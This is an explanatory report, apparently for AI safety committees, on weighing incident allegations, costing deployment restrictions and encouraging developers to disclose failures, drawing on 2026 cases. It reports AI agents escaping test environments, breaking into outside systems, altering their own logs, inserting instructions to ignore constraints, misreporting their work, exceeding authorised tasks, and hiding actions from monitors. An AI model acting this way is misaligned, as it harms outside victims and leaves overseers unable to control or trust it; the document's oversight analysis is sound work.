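A settlement shows only that both sides preferred its terms to the cost and risk of a trial. No judge or jury weighed the evidence, so it neither establishes the allegations nor clears the company, and the dismissal that follows is a formality. If companies settled 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, a settlement would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 62%. Even that small rise is doubtful here, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a whole group of cases at about the same time, and a company that settles strong and weak claims together reveals little about any one of them. The committee should usually keep the grade it would have given before the settlement.

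A settlement also binds only the parties to it. Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after news of the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In its complaint, the state describes the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old and seeks a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

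Governments often end such cases with a consent order, a settlement that a court or agency can enforce. Companies commonly sign without admitting the allegations, so the order is not a finding either. It can still be better evidence than a private settlement, because the regulator may have investigated first and the company may have agreed to some of the facts. The committee should read the order and raise the grade only for the parts the company has admitted or the published evidence supports.

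Bankruptcy can make a finding even less likely. Character.AI filed for it on 12 October 2026, and two days later 40 state attorneys general asked for safety and privacy protections in any sale. Their investigation had identified "potential" violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They sounded more certain when they wrote that the company had marketed the app "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. But a court filing presents one side's case, so its confident wording is not a reason to raise a grade.

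According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company planned to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that the buyer does not inherit the seller's debts and lawsuits. In early December it announced a buyer for the platform, including the AI models, with a court hearing on the sale due on 7 and 8 December. The allegations are about how the models behaved, so they remain relevant to a deployment decision no matter who owns them.

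The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This protects the children's privacy, but their chats are the best evidence of what the chatbots told them, and the company did not explain in its announcement who would keep the chats. The attorneys general also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Regulators who may need this evidence should ask the court, before the sale closes, to order that it be preserved. The company expects the sale to close around 31 December.

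### Attributing activity from the outside

After the German wiki episode, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for signs of OpenAI's agents. In *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), it attributed three kinds of activity to them: unauthorised edits, mostly on test pages; failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool; and millions of automated requests for data. It used words such as "believe" and "likely", and acknowledged that the activity was hard to attribute.

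Probable is a reasonable grade for the claim that OpenAI's agents made the edits. Wikimedia worked from its own records, and OpenAI has confirmed similar behaviour on the German wiki. Wikimedia also published a list of the edits (linked in Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), so other people can check them. But Wikimedia focused its search on OpenAI, which makes it easier to mistake another developer's agents for OpenAI's. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the list with its own logs.

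Wikimedia's suggestion that the traffic contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May is only Possible, since the foundation itself says that the traffic "may have" done so. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) cites Wikimedia's technology chief as saying that OpenAI admits its agents behaved unpredictably. That general admission does not confirm any particular edit or the cause of the outage.

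An outsider can usually trace activity to a developer at best, not to a particular model. The committee could therefore use Wikimedia's evidence in judging OpenAI's controls over its agents, but it would need OpenAI's logs before counting the edits against one version of a model.

### When the logs are missing or altered

If somebody destroys evidence that they had a duty to keep, a court may conclude that the evidence would have hurt their case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. Missing AI logs do not always justify one, because companies delete logs for ordinary reasons. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored.

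Whether an adverse inference is fair depends on how much more likely the logs are to be missing if the allegation is true than if it is false. The pharmacy chain's software deletes every log after thirty days, whether or not the agent made a mistake, so the missing log is not evidence of the double dose. But suppose the chain knew about a complaint on day ten and deleted the log by hand on day twelve. If 30% of companies with a real failure would do that, and 5% of innocent ones, the deletion would raise the probability that the allegation is true from 30% to about 72%.

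When a log is missing, the committee should ask whether the company knew of the allegation while the log still existed, whether it controlled the log, and whether it lost only the relevant part. A company that broke a promise to keep its logs deserves less benefit of the doubt than one that deleted them on a published schedule. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers extend the normal storage period when an incident needs further investigation, and keep logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. A committee can make this a condition in advance, so that everyone knows how it will treat missing logs.

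An agent may also alter its own logs, as some of OpenAI's did in July. It would be unfair to conclude from this that the company was hiding something, but if an agent could edit its log, a log with no sign of the alleged failure doesn't prove that the failure didn't happen. If the committee can show that the agent did edit the log, the committee should record the edit as a separate failure.

### Giving the developer a hearing

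The committee should tell the developer what the allegation is, when the event happened and, unless it could put somebody at risk, who reported it. It should then request specific evidence by a set date. Besides activity logs, it may need the exact model and system version, the settings, and sometimes access to the same version in the same environment, as Ezell and colleagues explain. An outsider or the committee should choose which logs to examine, because a developer could leave out the worst ones. If waiting could put people in danger, the committee can impose a temporary limit first and hear the developer soon afterwards.

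An unsupported denial should count for as little as an unsupported accusation. OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". That denial addresses the cause of his death, but a committee reviewing ChatGPT would also want to know whether its replies to him were acceptable, which it could judge from the conversations.

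A developer's silence is hard to interpret, because developers ignore so many incidents. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. The committee can learn almost nothing from a developer ignoring one angry customer's post, but if the developer ignores a formal request for a log it admits to having, the committee may reasonably treat the allegation as true until the log arrives.

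Accusers should be able to comment on the developer's answer, since they may know something that contradicts it. The committee should then give a written grade with reasons, and change it if new evidence appears. If the supplier finally sends the recording and it shows that the agent did warn the woman not to combine the drugs, the committee should lower the grade and tell everyone who received the earlier one.

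## Choosing a deployment restriction when the record is incomplete

A safety committee that has searched the logs, estimated what the search missed and graded the allegations still has to choose a restriction, or decide that the system needs none. When failures are costly but not catastrophic, it can do this in six steps:

1. Decide whose losses count and put a figure on the average failure.
2. Estimate how many failures the planned exposure would produce.
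3. List the possible restrictions, from extra monitoring to withdrawal.
4. Compare the cost of each restriction with the losses it would prevent.
5. Check which uncertain figure could change the choice.
6. Set a date for reviewing the decision and a condition for changing it.

### The coding agent's restriction

The software company in the earlier example wants to sell its coding agent and expects customers to run it 50 million times a month. It estimates an average loss of $20,000 per failure, counting engineers' time restoring files and customers' lost sales during outages. The estimate should include customers' losses even if their contracts prevent them from recovering the money, because omitting these losses would make every restriction look less worthwhile than it is.

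The search of one million runs found 12 established failures. If the search missed nothing, and customers use the agent much as earlier users did, 50 million runs would produce 600 failures and $12 million in losses a month.

The main proposal is to require a person's approval before the agent deletes data, changes a live product or sends anything to an outside service. The company expects this to prevent 90% of failures. If one run in 20 needs approval, and each approval takes about five minutes of an engineer's time, worth $5.60, this rule costs $14 million a month. The table compares the rule with three alternatives, whose figures are also invented. The cost of withdrawal is the value that customers and the company would lose without the agent.

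| Restriction | Failures prevented | Monthly cost | Net saving, counting only the 12 established failures | Net saving, corrected for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 20% | $3 million | −$0.6 million | $0.4 million |
| No access to live products | 50% | $8 million | −$2.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Approval rule | 90% | $14 million | −$3.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Withdrawal | 100% | $60 million | −$48.0 million | −$42.9 million |

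If the committee counts only the 12 established failures, the approval rule saves $10.8 million a month and costs $14 million, so the committee rejects it and would reject every other restriction too.

But the search's recall was only about 0.70, so the better estimate is 17 failures per million runs, or $17.1 million of losses a month. With that estimate, the approval rule saves about $15.4 million a month, and the committee adopts it. Nobody has found another failure, and the decision changes only because the estimate now includes undetected ones.

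Adding a second restriction can cost more than it saves. With the approval rule in place, the remaining failures cost about $1.7 million a month, so extra monitoring that stopped a fifth of them would cost $3 million and save about $0.3 million.

### Which uncertain figure could change the choice

The approval rule's advantage of $1.4 million is small, and every figure behind it is uncertain. The next table changes one figure at a time. The ranges for recall and for failures found come from the earlier estimates, and the other two are the committee's guesses.

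| Figure | Value used | Plausible range | Monthly saving across the range | The rule stops paying for itself if the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.82 | $19.8 million to $13.2 million | above 0.77 |
| Failures found per million runs | 12 | 6 to 21 | $7.7 million to $27.0 million | below 10.9 |
| Loss per failure | $20,000 | $10,000 to $40,000 | $7.7 million to $30.9 million | below about $18,100 |
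| Share of failures prevented | 90% | 70% to 95% | $12.0 million to $16.3 million | below 82% |

A better recall test is worth buying because the rule costs more than it saves if recall is above 0.77, and that value lies inside the range for recall. Under the same weak prior as before, there is about a 14% chance that recall exceeds 0.77, and in those cases the rule would waste about $500,000 a month on average. Knowing recall exactly would therefore be worth about $70,000 a month. A test with 400 planted cases would not measure recall exactly, but if it again found 70% of them, the saving would lie between about $14.5 million and $16.5 million, so even the low end would exceed the rule's cost.

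The small number of failures found is a bigger source of uncertainty than the 40 planted cases, so the company should also search more logs. If it searched 10 million runs and found about 120 failures, the planted cases would become the bigger source.

Most of the new planted cases should be severe. Suppose the $20,000 average comes from three severe failures costing $70,000 each and nine minor ones costing about $3,300 each. If recall is 0.31 for severe failures and 0.89 for minor ones, as in the earlier variation on this example, the approval rule saves about $32 million a month, more than double the estimate that uses one recall figure for all failures.

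The 90% figure also needs testing. The approvers would receive 2.5 million requests a month, and about 860 of them, or one in 2,900, would lead to a failure. People who have approved thousands of harmless requests in a row may well approve a harmful one out of habit. If they stop only 80%, the rule saves $13.7 million and no longer covers its cost. The company can measure the share they stop by slipping dangerous requests into the queue.

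When two options cost nearly the same, choosing the wrong one costs little, so the committee shouldn't delay the decision for months to settle a difference of $1 million.

### Why the allegations are a check on the estimate

Suppose customers have also made five allegations about the coding agent, and the committee gives them the same likelihoods as the five about the pharmacy chain's agent. It would then expect two to be true. Adding these two to the estimate of 17 would raise the approval rule's saving to about $17.2 million a month.

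Dividing by recall already allows for about five failures that the search missed. A true allegation about a logged run describes either one of those or one of the 12 that the search found, so adding it to the total would count the same failure twice.

The allegations can be used to check the estimate. Two true allegations are consistent with five missed failures. If the committee instead expected 15 true allegations about failures that the search had missed, there would be at least 27 failures in total, and recall could be at most 0.44. That is below the whole range estimated from the planted cases, so those cases were probably too easy to find. The committee should then correct the recall and recalculate.

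The committee should also look up the run behind each allegation. If the transcript confirms a failure, the committee can check whether the search had flagged it. If the search could not have detected the alleged kind of failure, such as sending confidential code to an outside service, the estimate of 17 excludes all failures of that kind. They need a separate search with its own recall test.

### Failures too rare and too severe to average

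An average loss is useful when failures are frequent enough to even out. Suppose the committee also fears that the agent could one day give an attacker control of software that banks and hospitals share, causing $5 billion of damage. The logs contain no such failure. By the rule of three, and assuming a recall of 0.70, a million clean runs rule out only rates above about four per million, and a rate that high would mean more than 200 such disasters a month.

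The committee therefore has to supply its own figure for the disaster rate, and that figure determines whether withdrawing the agent is worthwhile. At one disaster per billion runs, the average loss is $250 million a month, so withdrawing the agent for $60 million makes sense. At one per 100 billion runs, the average loss is only $2.5 million a month, much less than withdrawal would cost. No test that the company could afford would distinguish between these rates.

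Most of the damage would also fall on other people. A company worth $1 billion cannot lose more than that, so counting only its own losses would leave out at least four-fifths of the harm.

With a fixed threshold, the committee decides in advance which outcome it will not risk and which safeguards it requires before deploying an agent that could cause it, regardless of the average outcome. Stating the threshold as a probability doesn't work well. If the limit were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year, an agent that runs 600 million times a year would need a failure rate below 1 in 600 billion. Showing this by testing would take 1.8 trillion runs without a failure, or 3,000 years of use.

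Developers therefore tend to base thresholds on what a model can do, which they can test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

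According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra model. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The proof rule described earlier would have given the system the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI instead treated doubt as a reason for restriction, which makes sense when the feared loss is enormous and a delay does comparatively little harm.

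By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Among other evidence, the model had attacked a well-protected browser by chaining together previously unknown flaws, then run commands on the underlying computer. The threshold allowed release only with safeguards against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

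The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are enough. A threshold also covers only dangers that somebody thought to list.

### What developers' documents do with past incidents

Both conditions of OpenAI's Critical threshold concern what a model is able to do, so past incidents are only indirect evidence that a model meets it. A model might meet the threshold with no recorded incidents, or fall short of it after breaking into ten badly protected companies.

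OpenAI designed a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. It added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it could not solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if it comes from many tests. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 independent tests would still be compatible with a rate as high as 3%, and no attempts in 1,000 with a rate as high as 0.3%.

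OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, six days after publishing it. The company added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it built after training and how the decoy test relates to the breach. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. Staff must also put such models through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI calls this process "blocking", meaning that a model must pass it before anyone uses it internally.

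The only past incident *Path to Astra* discusses is the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI says, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That may be right, but a committee should ask to see the testing, because the claim uses an established failure as a reason for confidence in the product. The announcement does not mention the German wiki episode, which became public shortly afterwards, although some employees said they had known about it for weeks.

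Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the summer's break-ins. It has since added tests that target this behaviour directly, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules.

Anthropic also tested a suspected cause, which helps in judging whether an old failure should count against a new model. It trained a model on 80 flawed exercises, which earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic reports that its publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree there. If flawed exercises cause this kind of failure, a committee assessing a new model should ask how many were in its training, whatever the old model's record. But another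 language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic doubts that flawed exercises are the only cause.

### Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi dragged the victim 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

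The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Two are the department's determinations that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The other two concern conduct that made the company's testing an unreasonable risk or required an immediate suspension. KQED reported that the DMV faulted Cruise for not disclosing the full details of the crash. The agency said Cruise had not provided the complete video at first. Cruise replied that it had shared the video proactively and swiftly, so the parties still disputed the misrepresentation ground when the DMV acted.

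One crash is weak evidence of how often a fleet will crash. Cruise's incomplete account was more damaging because it weakened all of the company's other evidence. In the earlier example of a missing report, the company reported 90% of its failures, so the absence of a report lowered the estimated chance of a failure from 20% to about 2%. If the DMV now trusted Cruise to report only half of its serious failures, the absence of a report would lower the same estimate only to about 11%.

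The restriction suited this evidence. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could keep collecting data with a person ready to take over. The DMV also listed the steps Cruise had to complete to get its other permits back. It set no end date and said it would not reinstate the permits until it was satisfied that Cruise had completed the steps.

Cruise had five days to appeal, but instead it stopped its driverless taxis across the United States. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That report went to the federal regulator, so the admission did not settle the dispute over the video, but it did support the DMV's decision to distrust the company. Few contested allegations are likely to receive this much later confirmation.

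### The pauses of 2026

After finding its first three break-ins, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had strong evidence for the narrow conclusion that the configuration of the test environment, the only layer of protection it had relied on, had failed.

The conditions for restarting matched this finding. Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every partner that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Partners should check before each test that the environment has no internet connection, have the model try to escape under supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Both kinds of test had resumed by 31 August.

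For several weeks, Anthropic also paused unreleased models' riskier reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success). Most of it had restarted by the end of August, but Anthropic kept some exercises on hold until people could review them.

In its first pause, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It said it used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

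The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reports an allegation from Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any impact, which does not rule out a failed attempt. OpenAI could justify its pause without settling whether the allegation was true, because the research model's escape was established.

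OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a much vaguer condition than Anthropic's. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. It had sent teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. They escaped using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

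In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. A better condition for resuming training would have required their confirmation.

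A pause can fill gaps in the record as well as prevent harm. OpenAI learned of new escape routes only because it searched for them during its pause. In April, before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. A committee that orders a pause should therefore specify what staff must search for during it, or the company may resume with the same incomplete record.

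### A release that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes misreported what it had done, went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

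OpenAI acted on test results instead of waiting for the model to harm a customer. This was comparatively easy because no customer depended on the model yet. Withdrawing a product that people already use takes more from them, so a committee can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before withdrawing it when the harm is moderate.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, in tests, the model was also better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early. A committee that counted only unfinished tasks would have preferred it. Jain said that it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and may use the work in later versions.

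### What the European Commission can restrict

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. A provider that ignores a requested measure can be fined.

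The Commission normally has to gather evidence first. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers to the Commission's information requests are insufficient. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient. The sources who told Bloomberg to expect formal proceedings said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that argument, the Commission would not need to show that the breach was a serious incident under the Act.

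California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, while the European Commission was still asking questions four months after its enforcement powers began. The main reason for the difference is that driverless cars in California need a permit, which the DMV can suspend at once if it finds an unreasonable risk. AI models need no permit in the EU, so the Commission has to build a case before it can restrict one. This protects companies from hasty decisions but leaves users exposed if the suspicion is correct.

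### The cost of restricting too much

Restrictions prevent useful work as well as failures. OpenAI warns that its safeguards on GPT-6 Astra will sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work, and expects more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The same ability that makes the model dangerous also helps defenders. While testing its own security during the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that would have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they did not release the corrected version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

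Anthropic's spring security effort diverted roughly 150 product engineers, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The company kept this disruption from continuing indefinitely by giving each team strict criteria for returning to its normal work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

A committee also has to ask what people will use instead. If the company withdrew the coding agent and its customers moved all their work to a rival that fails 25 times per million runs, failures would rise from about 860 a month to 1,250. The company's own record would look perfect, but its customers would be worse off. Even the approval rule costs about $18,100 per failure prevented, which is only just worthwhile if each failure causes a loss of $20,000.

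The harm done by restricting a deployment is easy to underestimate because nobody files an incident report about a flaw that went unfixed or a project that started late. However, a company can lift an unnecessary approval rule in a day, but a catastrophic failure is permanent. The committee should therefore weigh the benefits of use as carefully as the harms when the possible losses are ordinary, and reserve fixed thresholds for outcomes it could not repair.

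### Reviewing the coding agent's rule

The committee adopts the approval rule for three months. During that time the company must plant 400 new, mostly severe failures in its logs, search 10 million runs, and slip dangerous requests into the approval queue.

The committee will lift the rule if the agent's failure rate before approval falls below about 15.6 per million runs, where the saving equals the cost, provided the loss per failure and the approvers' success rate are as assumed. With the rule in place, the same search would find only about one failure per million runs instead of 12, because the approvers would have stopped the rest. If the committee mistook this drop for an improvement in the agent and lifted the rule, failures would soon return to about 860 a month. The approvers must therefore log every request they refuse, and somebody must check which refusals prevented a real failure.

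Some events should bring the review forward. The committee chooses three: an established failure that costs more than $1 million, a new version of the agent, and a rise in approvers' mistakes.

The committee also has to decide what happens if it misses the date. The approval rule should lapse, because the choice was close and whoever wants to keep the rule should have to justify it. If the committee had instead blocked the agent under a fixed threshold, the block should stay until someone shows that the required safeguards work.

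## Keeping developers reporting when reports count against them

A committee that restricts systems because of reported failures gives developers a reason to report fewer of them, which they can do by searching less or not at all. Suppose two companies sell coding agents that fail equally often, 20 times per million runs. Company A searches a million logged runs with a method that catches 80% of failures, and finds 16. Company B searches 20,000 runs with a method that catches 50%, and has an 82% chance of finding none. A committee that compares the two records will restrict Company A's agent, although it is no more dangerous than Company B's.

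### When reporting pays

A developer that cares only about money will report a failure when:

cost of reporting < chance of outside discovery × penalty for concealment

The cost of reporting a failure includes legal claims and sales lost to any restriction. The penalty for concealing one is everything the developer loses if an outsider finds it.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to CNA. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will find a hidden failure, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and a restriction could easily cost more. The fine also applies only when the law requires a report, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. The expected fine for most of the 2026 break-ins was therefore close to zero.

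Now suppose that reporting would cost the developer $3 million, made up of $2 million in lost sales and $1 million in legal costs. If the developer hid the failure and was found out, it would pay the $1 million fine, lose $20 million from damage to its reputation, and also bear the $3 million it had tried to avoid, for a total of $24 million. With a 10% chance of being found out, the expected cost of concealment is $2.4 million, so keeping quiet is still cheaper than reporting.

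A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish a company for what it reports, provided the company meets stated conditions. If it removed the $1 million in legal costs, reporting would become cheaper than not reporting. A higher chance of discovery would have the same effect, as the table shows. The table's figures are invented, except for the maximum fine.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
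|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only, 10% chance of discovery | $3 million | $0.1 million | Conceal |
| All losses, 10% chance of discovery | $3 million | $2.4 million | Conceal |
| All losses, with a safe harbour | $2 million | $2.4 million | Report |
| All losses, 20% chance of discovery, no safe harbour | $3 million | $4.8 million | Report |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could add to the penalty for concealing known weaknesses. CNA notes that the agency can pursue companies that misrepresent their systems' safety in this way.

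The model assumes that the developer already knows about the failure. This is a serious omission, because a heavy penalty for hiding failures makes it riskier to find them, and a company that never looked can truthfully say it did not know.

### How developers disclosed failures in 2026

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

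OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September the company emailed the inbox where the agency running the portal takes security tips from the public. The 84-day delay in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* starts from the day of the break-in. Roughly 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and 29 passed afterwards. Telling the government as soon as it recorded the break-in would have removed only about a third of the delay. Removing the rest would have required an earlier search.

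OpenAI attributed the gap between discovering the incident and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its notification email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister and described the incident as "low impact". On 28 September, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved some credentials. The report was inaccurate even after a month of checking, which weakens the case for waiting.

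The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay unacceptable and set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI apologised for the break-in and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Other developers could instead conclude that reporting is risky. Much of the anger was about the delay, but the criminal inquiry concerns the break-in itself, and an early report might have led to one too.

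According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to admit Gemini's three break-ins, and admitted them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. The model predicts this delay when a company sees little chance of discovery, although a slow investigation could look the same. A developer can also warn the affected companies privately while keeping the failure out of the public record.

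Anthropic's July disclosure is harder to explain by expected fines, because the victims it had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins and no law clearly required an announcement. Anthropic may have expected more questions after OpenAI's admission days earlier. It may also have thought that a cover-up would hurt it more than the break-ins. Whatever the reason, the model leaves out motives that affect disclosure.

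OpenAI has also published facts that count against it. In its August report on the Hugging Face breach, it said that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. It published the six incidents of 16 September alongside its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, a research model had inserted instructions into its own notes to ignore its normal constraints, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). These disclosures followed press criticism of the company's silence about other incidents, so they were not entirely unprompted, although nobody had asked about these six.

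OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12, but its framework sets no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting outsiders go on the slow track, which would explain why the Medicare break-in is not among the six reports. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of such cases as soon as possible, but the firm deadlines still cover only the failures that are probably easiest to admit. OpenAI also cautions that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, as Varghese notes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*.

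Outsiders can make it riskier for developers to hide failures, but they often cannot tell whose agent they have found. A developer has less to fear from discovery if nobody can trace the agent back to it. Transluce, the independent lab that reported the attempted hack of the US Department of Education, also found unusual activity on other federal and state government websites. The lab could not attribute all of this activity to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*.

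### What aviation offers its reporters

American pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) attributes the system's success partly to NASA's role, because NASA has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

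Under the FAA's policy, a pilot who broke a rule can escape a fine or licence suspension by showing that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the policy excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years. Even if the pilot escapes the penalty, the FAA may still record the violation.

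This system is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. They add that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

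Aviation's immunity also protects individuals, so the closest AI equivalent would protect an engineer who misconfigured a test environment, not their employer. If the operator of an AI reporting system removed the names of models and developers from its reports, a committee could not use them to judge a particular product, but it could still learn which kinds of failure to test for.

Wei and Heim argue that a single reporting system can rarely both help the industry learn and hold companies responsible, because fines deter the people whose reports are most useful. Separate channels can do both jobs. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents. It also recommends an independent board to investigate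 significant cases.

### Making concealment a worse bet

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI made seven recommendations to US states and the EU in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The table shows how each would probably affect a developer's decision to report.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A fine could apply even if nobody suffered harm |
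| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | A fine could apply to failures in tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Understating a failure becomes harder, but reporting costs more |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Outsiders are more likely to identify the developer |
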